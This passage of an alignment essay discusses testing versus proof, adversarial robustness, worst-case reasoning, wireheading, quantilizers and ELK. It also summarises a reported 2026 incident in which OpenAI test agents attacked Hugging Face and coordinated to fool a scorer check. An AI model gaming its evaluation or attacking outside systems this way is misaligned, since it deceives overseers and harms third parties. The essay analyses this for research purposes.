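The conclusion is still correct, because another example supports it. Suppose the hidden set contains either all whole numbers or all except one. With an unlimited checker, the learner proposes "all numbers" and gets the missing number, if there is one. Now suppose the checker only checks numbers below 1,000 and any missing number is larger than that. The checker never finds a counterexample to "all numbers", so the learner has to rely on the members it receives. If it settles on "all numbers" after seeing a million of them, the missing number may be one it hasn't seen, but if it never settles on "all numbers", it is wrong whenever nothing is missing.

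Jha and Seshia also consider a checker that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct member the learner has already received. They find that this checker is weaker than an ordinary one for a learner with unlimited memory. For a learner with limited memory, they claim that it sometimes makes more families learnable, because it helps the learner recover members it has forgotten. That claim is doubtful, because their proof about the smallest counterexample lets the learner ask an ordinary checker about single numbers, and a learner that can do this could recover forgotten members too.

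The model also doesn't require the learner to detect when it has succeeded. In the threshold example, the learner's guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, but unless the smallest member seen so far is 0, a smaller one could still turn up. Similarly, a research programme could arrive at a safe scheme but have no way to establish that the search is over.

If there are finitely many candidates and each counterexample rules out at least one, the loop must end, but it may take a long time. The teaching dimension of a family of candidates is the number of examples a perfectly helpful teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out one of them. Jha and Seshia show that the loop needs at least this many examples. For some families, the teaching dimension is only one less than the number of candidates.

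Suppose a tester has one of 101 AI systems but doesn't know which. One of the 101 is safe in all of a hundred possible situations, and each of the others fails in exactly one situation, different for each system. If the tester has the safe system, each test rules out only the system that would have failed in that situation, so confirming that the system is safe takes all one hundred tests, in any order. A real AI system has far too many possible situations to test them all, so a guarantee has to come from an argument that covers many situations together.

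### What random tests establish

Random testing can support a claim about most situations, but not all of them. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent random tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1 percent. This holds however complicated the system is.

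The result has two limits even when nobody is trying to cause a failure. First, a service that answers a billion questions a year would still fail a million times at a failure rate of 0.1 percent. Second, the rate applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. If people start using the service for something else, the developers may learn very little about that use from the 3,000 results.

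The tests establish nothing about inputs chosen to cause a failure, for the same reason as in Yudkowsky's example of a program with a googol of bad inputs. Three million clean tests would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about one in a million, but choosing a single bad input would still make the system fail.

An attacker doesn't need to understand the system if the failure rate is close to the tester's limit. If the rate is exactly 0.1 percent, an attacker who tries 3,000 random inputs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and one is enough.

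### Defences that passed their own tests

Years of research on image classifiers show the difference between finding no counterexample and proving that none exists. A classifier assigns a label such as "cat" to a picture. People can often make it give a different label by changing the picture so slightly that it looks the same to a human. Many researchers have proposed defences against this and reported that known attacks no longer worked.

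Those defences often failed against attacks designed specifically for each one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on an effect that made standard attacks fail without removing the weakness. They broke six of these completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they studied, even though the developers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

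Defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating chatbots and AI agents. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, though the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

These teams chose which defences to test, so the numbers don't show what share of all defences would fail. They do show that a developer's own failure to find a counterexample can be poor evidence that none exists. The developers were like someone who searches only up to 8 in the toy case. Even a careful person who has designed a defence against the attacks they can imagine will have trouble imagining another, which is a good reason for the Builder and the Breaker to be different people.

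### A certified radius

Some defences come with a proof. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) run an ordinary classifier on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the ordinary classifier gives most often. An attacker who changes the picture still can't choose the noise.

The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each number in the picture. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every picture within a distance

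R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve to its left. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from working out the most damage an attacker could do. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the classifier has one straight boundary between the top label and the runner-up, and the attacker moves the picture directly towards it. The top label then has a probability of Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the fraction of the bell curve to the left of z.

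| Distance moved | Top label, at least | Runner-up, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No other classifier with the same starting probabilities can do worse than this, so the guarantee holds for any neural network, even one nobody understands, and also for attacks that nobody has invented.

Developers have to estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. Random tests are enough for this because the developers know exactly how the noise is distributed and the attacker can't change it. Suppose that 3,000 noisy copies of a picture all get the label "cat". The developers can then be 95 percent confident that the probability of any other label is below 0.1 percent. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a certified distance of about 1.5. The proof connects the tests to every picture within that distance, so they cover pictures an attacker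 chooses there, which the same number of clean tests could not do. The 5 percent chance of error comes from the sampling, and developers can reduce it by taking more samples.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label at a distance of 0.5 for only 49 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the other 51 percent, the method either gave the wrong label or couldn't certify the right one at that distance. The proof didn't rule out that an attacker could fool the classifier on these pictures, but an attacker couldn't necessarily do so on all of them.

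### Looking the same to a person

The proof is about distance, which only partly overlaps with the original worry about pictures that look the same to a person. A typical ImageNet picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, making 150,528 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than 0.002, too little for anyone to see.

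Suppose someone brightens the picture slightly by adding 0.05 to every number. A person would barely notice, but the distance is 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19, which is thirty times the certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover the change. It also doesn't cover moving the camera a little to the left, which can change most of the numbers even though the picture still plainly shows the same cat.

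The distance can also count two images as close when they should get different labels. In a black-and-white medical scan, a faint spot three pixels wide and three high might be the only sign of disease. If the spot differs from its surroundings by 0.2, removing it changes nine pixel values by 0.2 each. The distance is √(9 × 0.04), or 0.6, which is inside the certified radius of 0.64. The certificate therefore guarantees that the classifier gives the same label with and without the spot, so one of the two answers must be wrong.

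Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found this kind of mismatch in a standard test that uses small pictures and limits how much an attacker can change each pixel value. Their best classifier was right about 74 percent of the time under attack. From a small study with people, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off, at around 90 percent, because some of the altered pictures no longer showed what their original labels said. A classifier that scored 100 percent would therefore disagree with people about what those pictures show.

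Researchers can extend the definition to cover changes such as brightening, rotating or shifting a picture, and prove that the label stays the same. Each proof rules out more attacks. But nobody has shown that such a list would ever include every change that leaves a picture looking the same, or exclude every change that matters. For the scan, which changes matter depends on which spots are signs of disease, and a doctor may know that without being able to write it as a formula.

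## Must alignment guarantees hold against an adversary?

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier's label for a picture against any change an attacker makes within the certified distance. Wentworth and Christiano want a guarantee at least as strong from an alignment scheme, because both assume that if a bad case exists, something may well find it. If that assumption is wrong, researchers may be rejecting schemes that would have worked.

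### Who is the adversary?

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, separates six reasons for assuming the worst. He thinks people often confuse them, and says he did so himself until just before he wrote the essay.

His own mistake was to treat the training process as an adversary, like the AI system it produces. Suppose that one in a thousand of a misaligned system's possible plans would get past its human reviewers. The system will search for such a plan, so the plan's rarity offers little protection. Now suppose that one in a thousand of the models that training could produce is misaligned and would pass every test. Gradient descent doesn't search for harmful models, so the risk depends on how common they are, not on whether one exists. If it picks among the possible models without regard to the danger, the developers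 have a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a misaligned one.

The ELK counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it is likely to. Gradient descent acts like an adversary when the bad model scores higher, as the human simulator does when the labels contain mistakes, but not when the human simulator and the direct translator score the same.

Christiano therefore needs another justification for his worst-case standard, and he appeals to generality. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't think this is usually true, but a method that works under that assumption also works when there is no eavesdropper.

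People who assume the worst for different reasons should respond differently to the complaint that a danger is far-fetched. Shlegeris's suggestions are roughly these:

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| An opponent is choosing | Yes, it's a strange action, but something is searching for actions like it |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | No, it's about as likely as I say, so let's argue about the odds |
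| We want a general solution | Perhaps, but a solution to this case should also work in easier ones |
| Effort matters most in worse worlds | Yes, but that is where our work makes the biggest difference |
| There are many small risks | It probably won't happen, but we should still try to prevent it |

The fourth reason applies only to people who expect success. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. A small amount of extra progress then raises the chance about 25 times as much in a world where it is 50 percent as in one where it is 1 percent or 99 percent. People who expect success should therefore prepare for a world somewhat worse than they expect, rather than concentrate on the worst one, while people who expect failure should prepare for a world somewhat better than they expect.

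Shlegeris's fifth reason is that many individually unlikely scenarios can add up to a large total risk. A terrorist infiltrating the team that labels the training data is an unlikely cause of disaster, but he guesses that about a hundred scenarios are as plausible as that one. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 63 percent. His sixth reason, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

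In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski says he thinks alignment calls for unusually rigorous arguments because a failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. Someone with no training who has a day to design a bridge that won't fall down should probably not deliver a design. But high stakes are a reason to want a very low probability of failure, which is a weaker demand than success in every possible case.

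### What feedback cannot rule out

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Demski says he could forgive someone who concluded from the alignment literature that researchers confidently expect agents to wirehead. He thinks the mistake comes from reading a Breaker's questions as predictions. If a Builder proposed a scheme that relied on agents wireheading, the Breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

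His own claim is weaker, that reward signals "cannot possibly rule out wireheaders". Suppose developers reward an agent for picking up diamonds. Let D be the hypothesis that it wants diamonds, and R the hypothesis that it wants reward and understands how the developers assign it. Both agents would pick up every diamond in training. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | data) / P(D | data) = P(R) / P(D) × P(data | R) / P(data | D) = P(R) / P(D)

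because both hypotheses give the data the same probability. Ten thousand more diamonds wouldn't change the odds. If R was a million times less likely than D before training, it still is, and if they were equally likely, they still are. Gradient descent doesn't literally follow Bayes' rule, but the formula shows what the argument leaves open. Everything depends on which kind of agent training tends to produce before the reward distinguishes between them.

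One possible remedy is to give feedback on situations that haven't happened. Demski cites work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets feedback only on its current situation, so nothing it experiences contradicts the idea that only the reward number matters. People could instead describe a hypothetical situation in which the agent tampers with its reward, and give that situation a low score. The Breaker replies that the agent might then try to manipulate the people who judge these situations.

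### Turner's diamond example

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to Demski's account. He complained that builder–breaker makes people assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may lose touch with the real problem.

In Turner's example, developers start with a network that has learned to predict and imitate a large body of data. He conjectures that it has learned about training processes in general but doesn't model its own in detail. The developers then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Which motivations this strengthens depends on what is active in the network when it makes the rewarded decision, and on the tendencies of the learning algorithm. If the first updates strengthen something that responds to diamonds, the network will soon get most of the available reward, leaving little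 training pressure for it to pursue the reward itself.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the size of an update depends on how far the reward exceeds what the network predicted. If the reward is 1, the difference is 0.5 when the network predicts 0.5, but only 0.01 once it predicts 0.99. Training therefore reinforces a motivation much less if it develops late.

Turner admits that the argument may fail. But he thinks that when a Breaker points out that the agent might model its feedback, people often conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work and invent complicated schemes to remove the agent's incentive to do so. He would rather ask which training settings make the agent model its feedback and which don't. He suggests finding the concepts that drive the network's decisions before reinforcement learning starts, then checking whether training connects them to behaviour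 as theory predicts.

### Do values have to be robust?

Turner also argues more generally against requiring that a target survive strong optimization. He compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, his mother needs a way of judging that no plan he can think of would fool, while the second child has no reason to fool her.

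On this view, values are influences on decisions in particular situations, and they don't have to be perfect. Someone who likes candy might reach for it when they see it, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy. Wentworth hopes for a "true name" of human values, a formula that people could safely optimize very hard. Turner is fairly confident that his brain contains no such formula, even for candy.

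Turner accepts that people choose badly when their estimates are wrong, but thinks the damage depends on how they search. Suppose that several plans are equally good and that the errors in judging them follow a bell curve. The best-looking of three plans is overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, while the best-looking of a million is overrated by about 4.9. The damage can be much greater if some plans would deceive the judge. An agent that cares about diamonds can foresee that searching for such plans won't produce many diamonds, so it has a reason not to search for them. Turner thinks real agents that can reflect on their own thinking avoid the worst of the problem this way.

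Several readers doubted that this made the target much easier to hit. One pointed out that a small change in the strength of one value might suddenly make a terrible plan attractive. Turner agreed that such jumps would be a key source of danger and wanted to know which changes cause them. The same reader worried that an agent that values humans might decide to keep them alive but comatose, which is a problem of vagueness rather than deception. Another argued that a sufficiently reflective agent will work out what its scattered influences seem to be for, turn that into an explicit goal, and pursue it as hard as it can, so that Goodhart's law would then apply to the goal.

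Turner's argument removes one demand for robustness, because developers don't have to write a score that holds up under a search over every imaginable plan. They would instead need evidence that the agent's early motivations are about diamonds and stay that way as it becomes more capable. This is a claim about what training usually does, so experiments can test it more directly than a claim about every possible plan.

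### What Demski and Turner agreed on

Demski replied that Turner's argument about diamonds was a move the Builder could make. He sees the method as a search in which people examine promising ideas more closely and, if the alternatives look worse, return to ideas they had set aside. Someone who treats every counterexample as decisive is forgetting to return to those earlier ideas. He wondered whether this was a flaw in the method or in how people apply it.

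He also said that the Builder doesn't have to argue for safety in the worst case. If the Builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, the Breaker can point out that all ten might land tails. The chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high for a plan that humanity can try only once. With a billion coins, it is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, and the Builder can reasonably ignore it. An improbable counterexample may still matter if it suggests that there are many others like it.

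If the Breaker finds an assumption that an experiment could test, the Builder can test it, which is mainly what Turner had wanted people to do. He agreed that he had been criticizing the method as he remembered people, including himself, practising it, rather than its ideal version. He sketched a conversation in which the Builder defends reinforcement learning and the Breaker asks about specific details of training, and said the method would be productive if it worked like that.

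Demski still admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he didn't see how to generalize with confidence from today's systems to much more capable ones. He compared this to trying to learn what lies beyond the next hill by examining only the near side. He thought many of Turner's views assumed a fairly continuous range of minds, from humans and present AI systems to powerful future AI.

Demski and Turner also continued to disagree about large networks. Demski suggested that a big enough network already contains, by chance, small subnetworks that pursue diamonds and others that pursue reward. Training would then have to distinguish between them, but the reward can't do that. Turner expected the first updates to strengthen simple features, like those that detect edges in an image, and these features to shape later training. He denied that an agent would model its training and deceive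 its developers right away, but not that it might do so eventually.

The remaining question was whether simplicity favours the diamond-seeker. Demski said he would consider the worry about hidden deceptive goals basically solved if he had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process. But he doubted the obvious measures would work, because the shortest program that fits a lot of data about our universe may well contain a model of that universe, including the computers that train the agent. The ELK team had a similar problem with its complexity penalty, which sometimes selected the human simulator.

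Turner objected that Demski's argument about subnetworks would apply to any training signal, even a hypothetical perfect one, so it would mean that no training signal was safe. He didn't think Demski believed this. One commenter accepted the conclusion and said it might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard by default, while another called the argument bogus.

Turner also thought an agent could want reward and diamonds at once without disaster. Demski's reply used a small example:

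| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the first theory | 1 | 2 |
| Value on the second theory | 2 | 1 |

An agent that gives the first theory a 51 percent chance of being right and maximizes expected value calculates 1.49 for option 1 and 1.51 for option 2. It always chooses option 2, so the second theory always loses. If the two theories could bargain, they would agree to flip a coin, and each would get 1.5 on average. Turner expected something like bargaining, because an agent's other motivations would resist a plan that served only one of them. Demski agreed that bargaining would be safer but didn't think deep reinforcement learning would produce it by default.

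### Agents that studied their scorer

Demski and Turner had this exchange in 2022, when there was far less evidence about capable agents. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why.

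*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon worked out the answer the scorer expected, but they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. Many then worked together on ways to fool this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed with the answer they already had.

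These agents modelled the process that would judge them and tried to manipulate it, which Demski said feedback cannot rule out. If a Breaker had described this behaviour in 2022, the story would later have come true. The agents also responded to the scorer they imagined rather than the real one, so a Breaker who knew exactly what the real scorer rewarded might have predicted the simpler cheat and missed the attack.

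The incident is weaker evidence about Turner's conjecture, which concerns what a network learns at the start of reinforcement learning. The agents had finished training when they took the test, and Turner had allowed that agents might eventually model their training. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they valued a passing score for its own sake or had learned to persist at whatever task they were given. It does suggest one of the settings Turner wanted people to look for, since developers could run the same agents on possible and impossible tasks and compare how often they cheat.

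The investigation also doesn't show how common this motive is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 joined the message board where they planned this. The investigators chose those agents because they had joined, and relied heavily on often-unreliable AI systems to read the enormous transcripts. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. In Shlegeris's terms, an agent that studies its scorer is an opponent once it exists, but developers can't infer from one incident how often training produces such an agent.

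People who test models also disagree about how well the models understand their situation. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argues that frontier models are not very good at telling when they are being tested, and that people sometimes mistake other behaviour for consistent test awareness. The OpenAI agents knew about their test but were wrong about how it worked, so they neither fully understood their evaluation nor ignored it.

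### Experiments as a move in the game

Some researchers want people to turn builder–breaker moves into experiments on frontier language models. In one imagined comparison, Alice studies ELK for a few months, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and changes fields. Bob works on debate, gets small but tangible results, and feels he is making progress. The example seems to favour Alice, but a critic replied that nobody has proved either problem unsolvable, and that if people give up at the first theoretical obstacle, nobody will find out.

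The critic draws an analogy to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every case quickly, but fast methods exist for restricted kinds of cases. Similarly, a counterexample to an alignment scheme may describe a network that real training never produces. The critic still wants more people to learn to find theoretical failures, because those failures are a good source of things to test.

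Experiments would have helped with several of the ELK counterexamples. For example, researchers could build a small network in which direct translation is slow and measure how often training with a time penalty selects the human simulator. This would estimate how common the failure is under known conditions, but it couldn't show that the same proportion holds under conditions that haven't been tested.

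### Do exact definitions need experiments?

The dispute is sharper for people who look for exact definitions, because some of them see no role for experiments in their work. In *Agent foundations*, Altair compares being asked about experiments to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He thinks he already has enough information about agents but doesn't understand it. Turing worked out the theory of computation without running into problems that an experiment would have solved, and much of the theory of quantum computing existed before quantum computers did.

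One critic replied at length that he had chosen a flattering example. Computation turned out to have a neat mathematical theory, the critic argued, but many other intuitive concepts have not, and most elegant mathematics never has a practical use. The critic also asked why a theory of agency should tell us nothing about humans or current AI systems, which are available and cheap to study. Another commenter countered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments and mathematics have produced many of science's most important concepts.

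Altair then narrowed his claim to having no reason to run software at this stage. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic, and he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years, he still had no theory to test, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

The argument resumed in 2026 with *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a post that compares parts of the field to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's pseudo-algebraic formulas and criticizes researchers for building theories on top of theories without stating their assumptions. One defender replied that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and that people probably couldn't do meaningful experiments afterwards either. On this view, most experiments on current models study what is easy to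 observe, while the danger lies in what researchers can't yet observe.

Another participant agreed that superintelligence doesn't exist yet but denied that current models tell us nothing about it. They argued that many kinds of mind are possible, and the kind people eventually build will probably depend on what they are building now. The defender answered that a capable AI system might invent a new kind of AI, and nobody could predict what follows by studying its predecessors. This is the same problem as in Demski's hill analogy, except that here the AI system determines the course of development.

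A third participant gave a talk in Tokyo on agent foundations and afterward wondered whether any of it mattered. The field's theories are supposed to apply to every agent, so people should be able to check whether Claude's weights contain natural abstractions, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs as some theory describes. The participant had found few attempts to do this, and most of them only asked the models questions. A successful attempt would be useful, and so would a clear explanation of why the mathematics doesn't apply.

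Experiments can show whether a trained network meets the assumptions of a theorem about agents, though they can't prove the theorem. Some people think combining theory and experiment in this way makes no sense. They argue that if agency has a self-contained theory, as computation does, experiments add nothing to it, and if it doesn't, researchers should study something else. But a theory can be correct and still not describe a particular system. The 2002 proof about SSH remained valid when the attack showed that real receivers didn't match its model.

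At least one prediction from this kind of theory has been checked against some data. A commenter on Altair's post had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at approximating an idealized predictor that favours patterns with short programs. He reports that they apparently do, though he calls the connection to the theory very loose.

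## Are the two methods rivals or complements?

Demski told Turner that a Builder can answer an objection by running an experiment. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he treats definitions in much the same way. He thinks people look for exact definitions because they can no longer continue their game of builder–breaker without them.

### One game with two stages

Demski thinks of builder–breaker as a cooperative game. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe and are mapping the possible plans together. The Breaker mainly guards against accepting a bad plan, and the Builder against discarding a good one. A helpful Breaker looks for an objection that rules out many similar plans, because the Builder could get around a narrow objection with a small change to the plan.

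Early in the game, a plan may be a few sentences of English, and the failure stories are just as rough. A Breaker who thinks the plan is hopeless should try to show this with an equally rough story. If the Breaker can only find a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes this as a good sign, because the plan is now plausible enough that people have to make it more formal before they can judge it. The objections then become more formal too.

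Demski suggests defining the words that players keep running into during this process, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". He recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem until you have a vague but plausible plan in English, then asking which terms you need to define more rigorously to fill in the details. The new definitions may contain vague terms of their own, as Wentworth found when he started with human values and ended up working on abstraction.

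Demski recommends starting with the whole problem because the field has many named sub-problems but no plan that fits their solutions together. Someone who solves one sub-problem from first principles may produce a solution that no plan can use. A commenter added that, as far as they knew, nobody had managed to split alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately.

### Robust plans and safety margins

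The game is supposed to end with what Demski calls a robust plan, an argument for safety that states its assumptions clearly and keeps them as few and as plausible as possible. Each step of the reasoning is sound, and the conclusion is a meaningful guarantee.

The more uncertain assumptions an argument needs, the less likely it is to hold. If each assumption independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, an argument that needs two has an 81 percent chance of holding, and one that needs ten has a 35 percent chance.

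Several arguments can be safer than one. Demski suggests measuring this with a safety margin, the number of assumptions that can fail while still leaving a sound argument. Suppose there are three arguments for safety, one using assumptions A and B, another using B and C, and the third using A and C. If any one assumption is false, the argument that doesn't use it still works, so the safety margin is 1. If each assumption has the same 90 percent chance of being true, at least one argument holds 97 percent of the time.

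A single argument has a safety margin of zero, and Demski says people would love to have even that. He also warns that the margin is easy to inflate, since a paper could claim a margin of 6 by counting arguments that nobody should find convincing. The arguments may also share an unstated assumption, as the engineers did when they checked the radio and the power supply separately. If that assumption is false, all the arguments fail together.

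### Do robust plans need true names?

Demski doesn't think Wentworth's case for true names is exactly wrong, but he says it sounds like magic and finds it too restrictive. His counterexample is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015 while at MIRI.

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a system that always takes the highest-scoring action.

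Let C be a cost that the utility function leaves out. Then

E_Q[C] ≤ (1/q) × E_D[C]

where E_Q is the average under the quantilizer and E_D is the average under the base distribution. The bound holds because the quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution and scales up what is left, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If C is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, both averages are probabilities. A base distribution with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and q = 0.01 therefore give a chance of at most one in ten thousand.

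The earlier example, in which one of a million plans fools the cameras and gets the top score, shows how this works. Suppose the base distribution makes every plan equally likely.

| q | Plans left to choose from | Chance of the bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | Certain |

A quantilizer doesn't meet Wentworth's standard for a true name, because its guarantee fails under strong optimization. But the formula gives the limit on optimization for a given level of acceptable risk. If that risk is one in ten thousand, q can be no lower than 0.01.

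The formula also works without a definition of "catastrophe", because the same bound holds for every non-negative cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random apple is very likely safe to eat, even if you couldn't vouch for any particular apple.

*When to use quantilization* explains why no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose an adversary sees the strategy and then decides which actions have hidden costs. If the strategy takes some action far more often than the base distribution does, the adversary can put all the cost on that action. A penalty for unusual actions doesn't solve this, because the system may still take the same action every time.

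### What the bound assumes

Someone has to know that the base distribution is safe enough. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate its expected cost and how much risk to accept. It would take millions of random tests without a failure to support a failure rate as low as one in a million.

The bound also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Suppose that 1 percent of a person's likely actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1 percent have a hidden cost of 1,000. If a system imitates the person exactly, these effects cancel out. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might discard all the beneficial actions and keep all the harmful ones, which would then make up 2 percent of its choices, for an average loss of 20. If the hidden effects can be arbitrarily large, so can this loss, and only exact imitation gives a guarantee. According to *When to use quantilization*, allowing for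 hidden benefits as well as costs better models a fully general, autonomous task, whose effects may reach far into the future.

MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps in a row, and a person has a 1 percent chance of taking each one. The chance that the person takes all three is one in a million. If each step is in the top 1 percent when its turn comes, a system that quantilizes every step with q = 0.01 will certainly take all three. Choosing once among complete plans would avoid this, but it would require a base distribution over complete plans.

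Even if the assumptions hold, a quantilizer is useful only for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Demski's example shows that a meaningful guarantee doesn't always require a true name, but people may still need one if they want a system to search much harder than a quantilizer does.

### The charge that patches miss the hard part

A stronger case for rivalry is that a Builder could keep fixing schemes for years without addressing what makes alignment hard. In July 2022, Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most alignment research had this problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities carry over to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't. He cautions that he may be misrepresenting some of the plans he criticizes.

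Soares has two main worries about ELK. First, the system might gain abilities other than through gradient descent, much as people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks instead of their genes. Developers then might not be able to train bad behaviour away quickly. Second, the system's concepts might change too much for the reporter to follow. He imagines somebody scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and working out how the visual cortex represents what the animals see. Then one species invents language and starts thinking about topology, and the old tools are little help. If the reporter becomes capable enough to keep up, the developers have a second powerful system to keep honest.

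Soares is kinder to Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, and he supports some of the conceptual research funded by MIRI. He thinks these researchers have chosen a better problem to work on. If Wentworth's work succeeded, people might be able to identify a system's concepts even after the system had changed how it thinks, which Soares considers a step towards aiming the system at one of them. But he doesn't expect it to succeed, and he estimates that the conceptual research would take a century at the previous decade's pace to produce enough understanding to align a mind.

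Christiano replied that the story of the sharp left turn was too vague to help anyone design a better scheme. ARC looks for ways an AI system might think that would make ELK fail, and he wanted Soares to describe one, in effect playing the Breaker. Christiano had considered several sources of new abilities besides gradient descent, such as learning by trial and error after deployment. Some posed real problems, but he didn't think any ruled out ARC's approach.

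Wentworth objected that Christiano was assuming away what might be the hardest step, finding a concrete version of the problem that captures what is really wrong. After seeing similar obstacles in several schemes, Wentworth would try to work out what the obstacles have in common. He worried that focusing on one failure of one scheme would produce a definition too narrow to help with any other.

Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples of the difficulty and some account of where it would appear in a plan, not a formal definition. He was happy to generalize from a pattern of failures, but he didn't think the sharp left turn came from such a pattern, since existing schemes fail for more basic reasons. He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting and altering messages between two people, and a sceptic who complains that the real difficulty is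 that security is hard. Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it.

This exchange is good evidence that the methods are compatible, since the person most associated with true names accepted a defence of working from concrete failures. It doesn't show that Soares's worry is mistaken, because the sharp left turn may be real even if nobody can yet describe it well enough for a Builder to use.

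### The charge that definitions go unused

People who start with schemes complain in turn that a researcher can spend years defining something no plan needs. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay went further, arguing that people who don't understand the problem well may spend arbitrarily long looking for an exact version of a difficulty that doesn't exist.

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) describes making a related mistake. He has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and when an informal argument failed, he was tempted to fall back on equations. While trying to define goal-directedness, the quality of acting in pursuit of a goal, he published an ad hoc formula, and Wentworth pointed out the problem with it. Shimi had also written a post arguing that he didn't really need to look at how people would use the concept, but he later decided that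 he did.

Shimi thinks the danger is that people become attached to a formula and start studying it instead of the idea it was supposed to capture. A researcher may also judge the formula by the wrong standards. Mathematicians like elegance, but an elegant definition that leaves out an important detail captures the idea less well than a messy one that includes it. A definition also doesn't have to be as general as possible or use advanced mathematics. Shimi gives philosophers and social scientists the opposite advice, because he thinks they are more likely to formalize too little.

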